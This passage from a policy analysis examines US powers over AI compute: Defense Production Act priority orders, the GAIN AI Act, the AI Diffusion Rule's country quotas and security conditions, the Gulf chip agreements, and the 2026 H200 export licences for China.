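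In November 2026 the *Washington Post*, citing three people, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had discussed threatening to use the DPA to make Nvidia's board reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive (summarised in Haslam, 2026, *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*). The board did reinstate Huang, but the Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (*Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, 2026).

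The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's managers. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* cites an official as saying the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production. That could cost Nvidia profitable commercial sales, so the threat would matter even if the government never placed an order. Whether or not officials discussed it, the law lets them pressure Nvidia for reasons that have little to do with who needs chips.

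### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have put all American buyers ahead of some foreign ones. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced it in 2025 so that American customers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants", a phrase quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. The bill would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

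Under the Senate's version of the GAIN AI Act, a company seeking an export licence to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern" would have had to certify that it had first publicly offered them to American buyers, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. About two dozen countries, including China, were listed as countries of concern. Some summaries describe a broader rule than the Senate's, saying that chipmakers would have had to serve Americans before selling anywhere abroad.

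American buyers were waiting up to a year for chips, so a right of first refusal could have worked almost as a ban on sales to China. In a glut, the same rule would have allowed nearly all of those sales. The bill therefore made sense as a way to protect American supply, but how tightly it restricted exports would have depended on how many orders were unfilled, not on how dangerous the exports were.

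The bill's Senate backers included the senior Republican and Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed. Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. The leading AI developers took no formal public position. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that developers who want Nvidia's chips have reason to keep quiet because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line." If he is right, Nvidia already has a private power to prioritize orders, with no published rules and no appeal.

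Opponents of the GAIN AI Act said the risk of an American shortage was exaggerated and foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, according to the legal news site Mondaq. CSIS, a Washington think tank, objected that the bill covered even older chips that posed no security threat. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, asked senators to drop the bill. The administration feared it would undermine a plan to spread American chips around the world and conflict with recent deals on sales to China, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*.

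In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for its annual defence bill, which included GAIN, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't measure support for GAIN. The House version had no such provision because a proposal from Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi never reached a floor vote. In December negotiators reportedly left GAIN out of the final text. In *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, Shilov attributes the omission partly to Nvidia's lobbying. By July 2026 the Senate was considering other bills, including one that would give Congress a say over export licences, according to a page from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

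The bill's supporters were right about the shortage, since Nvidia could not meet demand in 2026. But GAIN would probably have freed few chips that year. Beijing was already keeping most of the licensed H200s out of China, and the American companies best placed to buy any others already own most of the world's compute. A university or safety laboratory would have had the right to buy chips but might not have been able to afford them.

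A president may be able to keep scarce goods in the country without new action by Congress. In April 2020 the government used the DPA's allocation power to restrict exports of masks and gloves.

### What these powers could do for safety

A priority order would be most useful to safety oversight just before a powerful model's release, when testers need many GPUs at once. Reserving 1,000 H100s for a month would take less than 0.1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so the displaced customers would lose little. The government could also reserve the chips in advance under a rated contract and place orders as models arrived, which would reduce the harm if the law lapsed.

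But GPUs are of no use to testers who can't get the model. A supplier may generally refuse a rated order for something it doesn't sell, and developers of closed models don't normally sell their weights. Congress would do better to require access for testing in a separate law and use the DPA only to provide the GPUs. That law could also bring back the 2024 reporting rule, so that a new president couldn't cancel it on taking office.

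The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a House bill to extend the DPA until 2031, could make routine testing harder. It would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by August the Senate had no matching bill. The restriction is a reasonable response to a very broad power, but it might force a president to declare an emergency just to obtain a month of GPU time. An exception for small orders placed by a named testing body would solve that.

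### The danger of executive control

The same power could help a president direct compute to political allies or to a surveillance programme. The president decides what national defence requires, and a company that depends on federal contracts and export licences may be unwilling to challenge that decision in court. Companies offered the Genesis Mission computing credits as gifts, but they would find it harder to refuse a request for credits if the alternative were a priority order.

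Presidents' use of the DPA's subsidies gives grounds for concern. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to favour particular industries. In April 2026, for example, President Trump declared natural gas transmission essential to national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that DPA money went to projects that Republicans supported, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities in its 2027 budget, more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion that Congress had provided since 2020.

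The same president controls both subsidies and priority orders, although they are different powers and one can be abused without the other. Priority orders also need less money from Congress, because the displaced customers bear much of the cost.

A time limit would help. A proposal filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit government control of a material's distribution in the civilian market to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. For compute, Congress could also cap the share of a supplier's capacity that the government may take, and require the government to publish each large order, including its user and purpose. A cap of 1% would leave ample room for safety tests but too little for a president to equip a favoured company. Secret military work would need an exception, and Congress should require the government to report any use of it to the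 congressional intelligence committees.

### Why compute is harder to divide than steel

The wartime Board knew roughly how much steel went into a ship, so it could check the Navy's claim for steel against the number of ships the Navy planned to build. AI developers have no comparable figure. They generally expect more compute to produce a better model, so their stated need has no natural limit. A board could check a request for compute to run a fixed set of safety tests much more easily than a developer's claim that it needs another 100,000 GPUs.

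Steel was also easier to allocate than compute. A shipyard with half its steel could build roughly half its ships and keep any spare steel for the next quarter. Half a cluster may be too small for a planned training run, and unused GPU-hours are lost, so a board would have to allocate whole clusters for set periods.

The greatest difference is where the materials come from. The Board controlled three metals that almost every weapon needed and American mills produced in huge quantities. Memory chips are the closest equivalent today because they limit how many GPUs Nvidia can deliver, but South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory, and TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the processors. A priority order can change who receives Nvidia's next shipment, but it can't compel a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. To control the supply as the Board did, the United States would need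 both governments to agree.

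## The AI Diffusion Rule: chip quotas for countries

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration limited how much compute most other countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set the limits in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It is the most detailed compute quota any government has written.

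The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026, in a rule that also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the Diffusion Rule was never enforced, its effects can only be predicted, but later events have tested some of the predictions made in early 2025.

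### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but made access easy for some countries and nearly impossible for others.

| Group | Members | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No country quota, and usually no licence |
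| Middle | About 150 others, including Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Quotas |
| Bottom | About two dozen places, mostly under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | BIS presumes refusal |

The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. An Indian company building a data centre in France would still have needed a licence, and a Chinese company there would have faced a presumption of refusal.

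The White House described the 18 partners as countries that protect technology well and share American security interests, but the rule contained no test that another country could pass to join them. Poland and the Baltic states, all close military allies, were among the 17 of the EU's 27 members placed in the middle group. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers from this that Washington also wanted partners able to enforce export controls as strictly as it does.

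### How much each country could buy

BIS wrote the quotas in TPP. Dividing by the H100's 15,800 or so gives the number of H100-equivalents.

| Route for the middle group | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country quota with an agreement | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per company and country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

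Each country's quota was a single total covering three years. BIS would presume approval of each licence application until a country reached its total, and then refuse the rest. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more chips than it listed, which would have discouraged the kind of speculative ordering seen in China. But the rule did not reserve any of a country's quota for particular users, so a quick commercial buyer could have used it up before a university applied. CSIS expected governments to step in and decide who got the chips.

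Every middle-group country had the same quota, whatever its size. The 25,000 GPUs that India plans to add to its portal could exceed its quota if they are all B200s, since CSIS counts a B200 as about 2.3 H100s, which would make them worth about 57,000 H100-equivalents. Portugal's quota would have covered the first phase of the large gigafactory it backs, but even a doubled quota would have fallen just short of the minimum after expansion.

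To double its quota, a government had to agree with Washington to align its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with American ones.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the country's total. A university could have bought 1,700 H100s every year this way, more than all the H100-class GPUs on NAIRR's list. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before shipping 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) adds that sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor.

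The exemption was generous enough to undermine the country quotas. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one customer, but thirty separate companies could together have imported more than a country's entire quota in a single year. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic put the cost of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and urged BIS to lower the limit to deter smuggling. A lower limit would also have hurt honest universities and hospitals. Requiring buyers to show a year later that they still had the chips might have caught more smugglers while burdening honest buyers less.

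### What approved companies could install

A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive shipments without a licence for each one. The rule had two kinds of validated end user.

A company from any country outside the bottom group could become a national validated end user, but it needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. Its allowance rose from 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company's chips stopped counting against the country's quota once it had this status.

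Only a company headquartered in the top group of countries could become a universal validated end user, which let it build almost anywhere outside the bottom group. BIS limited the shares of its advanced AI chips that the company could place in different parts of the world, but set no fixed allowance. The table applies those limits to a company with one million H100-equivalents.

| Location | American company | Company from another top-group country |
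|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 | No minimum |
| All top-group countries, including the United States | At least 750,000 | At least 750,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 250,000 | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 70,000 | At most 70,000 |

An American company with a million chips could therefore put 500,000 at home, 250,000 in the 18 partner countries and 250,000 in the middle group. The 7% limit would allow it 70,000 chips per country in the middle group, so it would need at least four of those countries to place all 250,000. If it already had 70,000 in Malaysia and wanted to add 10,000, it would have to enlarge its whole fleet by about 143,000 and put the other 133,000 elsewhere.

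These percentages favoured companies that were already large. A newer cloud company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia under universal status. Google, with roughly 5 million at the end of 2025, could have put about 350,000 there. CSIS expected Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, to exceed its 7% limit. Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025).

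### A larger quota in return for security

Validated companies earned their larger allowances by protecting their chips and the weights of advanced models. Among other things, they had to:

- guard each data centre round the clock, or install intruder detection with a 15-minute response, and have no windows in its core server areas
- show that they no longer depended on Chinese advanced chips or networking equipment
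- vet staff, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government or military of a bottom-group country
- keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data
- log how customers used the systems
- report their chips to BIS twice a year, facility by facility, and open their records to inspection

An accredited assessor had to confirm the main security measures every year. National validated end users also had to list their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. One method is to measure how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a nearby secure server.

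The rule was unusually specific about how to protect model weights. Companies had to monitor how much data could leave through every interface that touched the weights. If an interface was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, it could offer only a narrow service, such as answering prompts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most video streams. Nearly any ordinary connection to such a model would therefore have been limited to a narrow service.

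The reward was large enough to change behaviour. A data-centre company in Malaysia could compete with every other local buyer for 49,900 H100-equivalents, or meet the conditions and have up to 320,000 of its own. There was a precedent in the United Arab Emirates, where buyers had needed licences for American chips since 2023. G42, an Emirati technology company, got access after it sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and entered a partnership with Microsoft. Carnegie Endowment reports that those negotiations took months and frustrated most of the people involved. The rule replaced such case-by-case negotiations with published terms.

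None of the merit-review programmes in earlier sections requires this much security. NAIRR, for example, leaves security to each machine's operator. But the Diffusion Rule's conditions mostly dealt with theft and misuse by foreign governments. They required no test of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. BIS also stated that nothing in them prevented a developer from deliberately publishing its weights, so a company could legally release a dangerous model that it had to protect from theft. This was a serious gap for a rule that BIS justified partly by the danger of AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons.

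### Keeping frontier training in trusted places

The controls on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. When BIS wrote the rule, no model had reached that level. The threshold would have risen automatically as developers published better open-weight models. Validated companies needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold in a middle-group country or for a customer with headquarters in one. They could still fine-tune such a model, within limits, and let customers use it. A bank in Brazil could therefore have used the best American models even if the country had no advanced chips.

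The country quota did less to prevent frontier training than the ban did. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, H100s need about 70 million GPU-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. A country that put its whole quota in one cluster could have performed them in about 59 days. Few countries would have managed to buy and connect so many chips quickly, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to the developer's application to transfer the weights. But the quota alone would have been more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it.

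The other concern was diversion, which Malaysia illustrates. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis figures, expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The quota of 49,900 H100s would have severely constrained that growth, since that many chips need only 46 megawatts at Isambard-AI's power consumption per chip. CSIS named Malaysia as the country with the most to lose. But ByteDance alone expected to lease 628 megawatts there. Chinese companies could have used those chips remotely without importing any, which earlier rules on shipments did not cover.

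Smuggling cases also supported the government's argument. Anthropic cited a case in which prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips. Limiting the number of chips in a country is a crude response because it also punishes honest buyers, but it requires less information than tracking every chip. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* recommended technology that verifies a chip's location, and strict import limits for countries, including allies, that don't enforce American controls. That approach would tie a country's access to its record on diversion, which seems fairer than giving 150 countries the same quota.

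### Scarcity and the American cloud companies

*The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, made the broadest objection. It argued that Washington would create an "artificial scarcity" of chips in the middle group and let a few American companies distribute them. Those companies, it said, would probably concentrate on three large markets at 7% each and neglect most others. They would also grow close to the officials who supervised them and press for rules that kept competitors out.

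Brookings also predicted that the quotas would reduce world demand for American chips, which now looks doubtful, at least during a shortage. With Nvidia unable to fill its orders, a chip that the rule kept out of Malaysia would probably have gone to a buyer in the United States or Europe. The quotas would have changed who got the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. Anthropic supported the rule on similar grounds, arguing that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build both at home and abroad. Anthropic competes for those chips, so it stood to gain if more stayed in America.

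The charge of favouritism is harder to dismiss, although the size of the allowances does not fully support it. A national validated end user could eventually have installed 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country, while an American company needed a fleet of almost 4.6 million before its 7% limit allowed as many. The American company's advantage was mainly speed. BIS planned to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but set no such deadline for national status, which also required an arrangement between governments if the company came from the middle group.

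The delay mattered, according to CSIS, because a new data centre usually carries large loans, and its owner must make payments whether or not the racks are full. An owner in Malaysia still waiting for approval could have either lost money every month or rented the building to an American cloud company that already had universal status. CSIS expected many to rent, and thought the cost of moving data and retraining staff would then keep customers with the American companies.

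The administration openly wanted this outcome. The White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails." A government may reasonably pursue both security and market share, but pursuing them in one rule made it hard for other countries to tell which conditions were meant for security.

### Would buyers have turned to China?

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Industry opponents argued that it would give most of the world's AI market to Chinese suppliers. The administration replied that China could not export advanced AI chips in large numbers while it lacked enough for itself. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Huawei did not appear to have built a data centre with its own advanced AI chips anywhere outside China.

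Events so far have favoured the administration's side. Huawei still can't meet demand in China, and the rule's quotas ran only until the end of 2027. A country that was denied American chips in those years would have had few Chinese ones to buy.

The more serious long-term risk was that middle-group countries would develop their own chips. CSIS thought they might work together on chips good enough for ordinary business use, though behind Nvidia's best. Brookings named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as countries able to invest in alternatives. Such projects take many years, but a government is more likely to start one if it believes Washington will always decide how much compute it may have.

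Chinese models could also have spread much faster than Chinese chips. CSIS pointed out that the rule restricted closed weights but not published ones, which made open-weight models more attractive, and that Chinese developers led in publishing them. Chinese open-weight models have since gained users in India and in South Korea, which was in the top group, without any American quota in force. The quotas were clearly not needed to start this shift, though they might have sped it up.

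### Caps that fell behind

CSIS also objected that the quotas would shrink as chips improved. It calculated that a quota equal to the TPP of 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 B200s, 13,200 GB300s (a newer Nvidia chip) or 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. These figures can mislead because each newer chip is more powerful. A country with 13,200 GB300s would have about the same processing power as one with 50,000 H100s and would use less electricity.

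A country at its limit would have lost out mainly by falling behind the leading developers as they grew, even if its existing chips remained just as useful. The quota equalled about half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, but less than 3% of the fleet two years later.

The limits for American cloud companies avoided this weakness because they were percentages. A company that doubled its fleet could double its chips in Malaysia. BIS could have set country quotas as percentages too. A quota of 0.25% of the world's stock of AI chips would have come to about 50,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the number BIS chose, and would have risen as the stock grew. BIS planned to review the quotas for years after 2027, but three years is a long time in this market, and CSIS recommended revising them annually.

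### Authority over 150 countries

BIS could have addressed several of these complaints with a better design. It could have indexed the quotas, based them on population or existing use, and decided national applications as quickly as universal ones. It could also have set out what a country must do to move to a higher group. CSIS suggested a new group between the top and the middle, for countries with large investments at risk and better enforcement of export controls. Even Anthropic, which strongly supported the rule, wanted countries with good security to be able to change groups.

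None of this would have satisfied a government that rejected Washington's right to set any limits. BIS claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination, so a Brazilian company's order for chips from a factory in Taiwan could depend on a US licence. BIS (2025) recorded 67 public comments on the rule, but it had published the quotas before asking for comments, and no middle-group country had a vote.

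The restriction on frontier training was the hardest part of the rule to justify to the people it excluded. A company in India could meet every security condition and still need special permission to train a model at a level open to its competitors in Belgium. CSIS reported the common defence that few of these countries would have competed anyway, and answered that telling someone they would never have won is very different from telling them they "are not allowed to try." Supporters can reply that preventing the spread of dangerous systems always means excluding someone, and that getting 150 governments to agree could take longer than building those systems. That is a good argument for an emergency measure, but a less convincing one for a permanent ranking of countries, especially when the top group does not have to test its own models.

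A related objection was that the rule left middle-group countries dependent on the United States. Either government could end the arrangement behind a company's national status, and BIS could then revoke that status. The Fable shutdown in June 2026 showed that these countries had good reason to worry. A treaty with a notice period would have reassured them more than an American regulation could.

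The rule was more legitimate than private bargaining in one respect, because its numbers, conditions and reporting dates were public. BIS also planned to post each country's remaining quota online. Governments could therefore see the limits they faced and plan accordingly.

The way the rule ended largely removed that advantage. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the Commerce Department's announcement that it would not enforce the quotas was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the quotas therefore remained legally in force, and companies that had relied on the announcement faced some risk of penalties for up to five years. For eighteen months, the limits in the regulations differed from those in a press release. A foreign government that was asked to remove Chinese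 equipment in return for a larger quota would have had good reason to doubt that the next president would honour the bargain.

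## US chip licences since 2025: approval case by case

The Diffusion Rule would have set in advance how many chips companies in each country could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and instead set the numbers through negotiations with each country and decisions on each sale.

An exporter, usually the chipmaker, asks BIS for a licence that covers a particular buyer, quantity and set of firms handling the goods. BIS consults other agencies, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Under a "presumption of denial", the exporter has to show that its sale deserves an exception, whereas a case-by-case review has no default answer. BIS publishes which standard applies but normally keeps the decisions confidential, so outsiders have had to rely on announcements, leaks and one release of records in November 2026.

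### The Gulf agreements

President Trump toured the Gulf the same week his administration abandoned the quotas. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, which would have a thousand times the power supply of Isambard-AI. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the Emirati company that had earlier given up its Huawei equipment, and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. If all the chips were B200s, one year's imports would equal about 1.15 million H100s, 23 times the country quota that the Diffusion Rule had set for three years.

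In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect the chips from diversion. The investment condition works much like a price, except that the buyer meets it through construction projects in the US.

Six months later, in November 2025, the Commerce Department granted the first large licences for Gulf companies. It allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. That is about 133,000 H100-equivalents per company by CSIS's conversion. Humain planned for many more chips, up to 600,000 from Nvidia in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years.

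| Country | Quantity | Share for American companies | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 500,000 chips a year, according to 2025 press reports | 80% | Approved companies stopped needing licences in July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s for Humain | None of this licence | Licence granted in November 2025 |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips through 2028 | Up to two-thirds | Approval announced in November 2026 |

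In July 2026, the United States let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the companies that benefit. The official notice cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth more than $1 trillion. These are ordinary reasons to favour an ally, but help in a war is weak evidence that a data centre can stop its chips from being diverted.

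Qatar's approval followed on 23 November. Up to 200,000 of its 300,000 chips will go to American-owned data centres, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The other 100,000 are for Qai, a Qatari AI company (iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026)).

One argument for the large American share in these deals is safety, because an American cloud company answers to American officials and courts wherever its machines are, and it can cut off a customer. But the local share is large too. One year of G42's reported allowance, if taken as B200s, would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. The Diffusion Rule would have required BIS's permission for such a run. The announced terms of the Gulf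 deals cover security and investment, but they don't include testing the models trained on the chips.

Deliveries are much harder to trace than promises. The clearest early figure came from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, or roughly 6,800 H100s, under licences from the Biden administration. In October 2026, Nvidia said its plans in the UAE and Saudi Arabia "have not changed" despite the Iran conflict (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). That statement does not confirm any shipments, and the July change may make them harder to trace, because sales that need no licence leave no licence record for Congress to examine.

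### The terms for China

The administration put its conditions for chip sales to China in writing. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and the MI325X is just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are well above it.

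To qualify, the exporter has to certify that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States
- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for one
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States
- no military or otherwise prohibited user will get the chips
- the buyer will vet its own customers and block unauthorised remote access
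- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment

The second condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, which the administration had opposed a few months earlier. Nvidia probably could not meet the condition literally when some American buyers were waiting up to a year for chips, but the rule lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account, so a long wait can count as normal.

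The policy is officially case by case, but its volume limit is a quota. If Americans have bought a million H200s, Chinese customers can buy at most 500,000. The ceiling rises only when Americans buy more H200s, and it should barely grow because they have less reason to buy them as newer chips appear. This avoids the mistake of letting sales to China expand automatically with the whole American fleet.

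The laboratory checks that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, but not how it will be used. Responsibility for its use falls mainly on the Chinese buyer, which must describe its security measures and control how its cloud customers train and run models. The exporter must also name remote users from eight countries, including China, Iran and Russia. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this a significant departure, because BIS had long held that renting out a chip over a network was not in itself an export.

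None of the conditions concerns the safety of models built with the chips. Like the Diffusion Rule, the policy would let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### How the 25% charge works

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its share when the chips enter the country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January policy applies only to chips exported from the United States and requires them to be tested there, so chips bound for China must enter the United States first. When they do, they face a 25% import tariff, which was announced the day before the rule took effect. Chips for American data centres, research and start-ups are exempt from the tariff.

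Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The 25% tariff on that amount would come to $600 million, but it applies to the chips' value at import, which may be lower than the sale price. By comparison, Congress was preparing to give BIS $235 million for a whole year, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

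The money is trivial in the federal budget, so the need for revenue probably didn't drive the policy. But the charge makes the policy harder to defend. A 25% payment does not remove any threat that H200s in Chinese hands pose to American security, and if they pose none, it is unclear why exporters need a licence.

### Who asked and who was approved

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's records of applications to sell H200s and MI325Xs to China. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that permits disclosure in the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed in the Act's history. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports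 that BIS approved 21 applications in that period, for a total of 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips that companies had asked to sell.

Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) gives the quantities that four large companies requested and received. The row for other buyers is the total minus those four companies' quantities.

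| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | 7.9% |
| All others | 2,298,210 | 607,868 | 26.4% |
| Total | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 25.5% |

Tencent's 100% approval rate may be misleading. J News Network also reports that Nvidia applied in December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s. If Nvidia later cut that request to 150,000, perhaps after a hint from officials, the approval covered only 34% of the chips first requested.

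The overall approval rate is weak evidence of strict scrutiny for a similar reason. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that officials had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But companies may have padded their requests, as in Canada's GPU competition. Alibaba alone sought more chips than BIS approved for all of China.

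### What rule could explain the pattern

Some of the numbers closely fit a limit per buyer. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* reported that officials were discussing a cap of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, including AMD's chips. Alibaba got exactly 75,000, while Baidu and BYD asked for fewer and got all they requested. The exception is Tencent, which got 150,000, exactly twice the proposed cap. The records combine Tencent with its subsidiaries, so officials may have counted two Tencent companies as separate buyers. If so, they don't appear to have done the same for Alibaba, whose total also includes affiliates.

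A ceiling on total sales seems to have mattered as well. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the 50% limit would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents. BIS had approved 98% of that number by May. This could be a coincidence, since the estimate is rough and the limit applies to each product separately. But a ceiling of about 900,000 and a cap of 75,000 per buyer would explain most of the table even if officials had not judged anyone's trustworthiness.

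There is little evidence that they did judge it. The Defense Department lists all four named companies as Chinese military companies, its label for firms it believes have military ties. BIS approved 24% of the chips sought for those four and 26% of the chips sought for everyone else, so the designation made almost no difference, though the department listed some of the companies only after BIS had approved their licences. The risk of diversion doesn't explain the pattern either, because Nvidia and AMD rated it "low" in every application.

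Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the large share for listed companies cast doubt on whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions, and Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Both accounts could be true if most of that time passed before anyone examined the buyers.

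If officials did apply two numerical limits, they should have published them. Buyers would have had less reason to inflate their requests, and Congress could have asked why Tencent got twice as much as Alibaba.

### From approval to delivery

If all 879,868 approved chips had been delivered, they would have equalled roughly half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and increased China's installed AI capacity by 40% to 80%. None had shipped when BIS compiled the records in May, and Beijing's own limits on purchases kept most of them out of the mainland during the summer.

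Shipments then appear to have increased, given the $2.4 billion of sales by late October. At about $23,500 a chip, the price implied by Anthropic's 2025 estimate for H100s, that sum would buy about 100,000 chips, or 12% of the number approved. The actual number sold is probably lower, since an H200 costs more than an H100.

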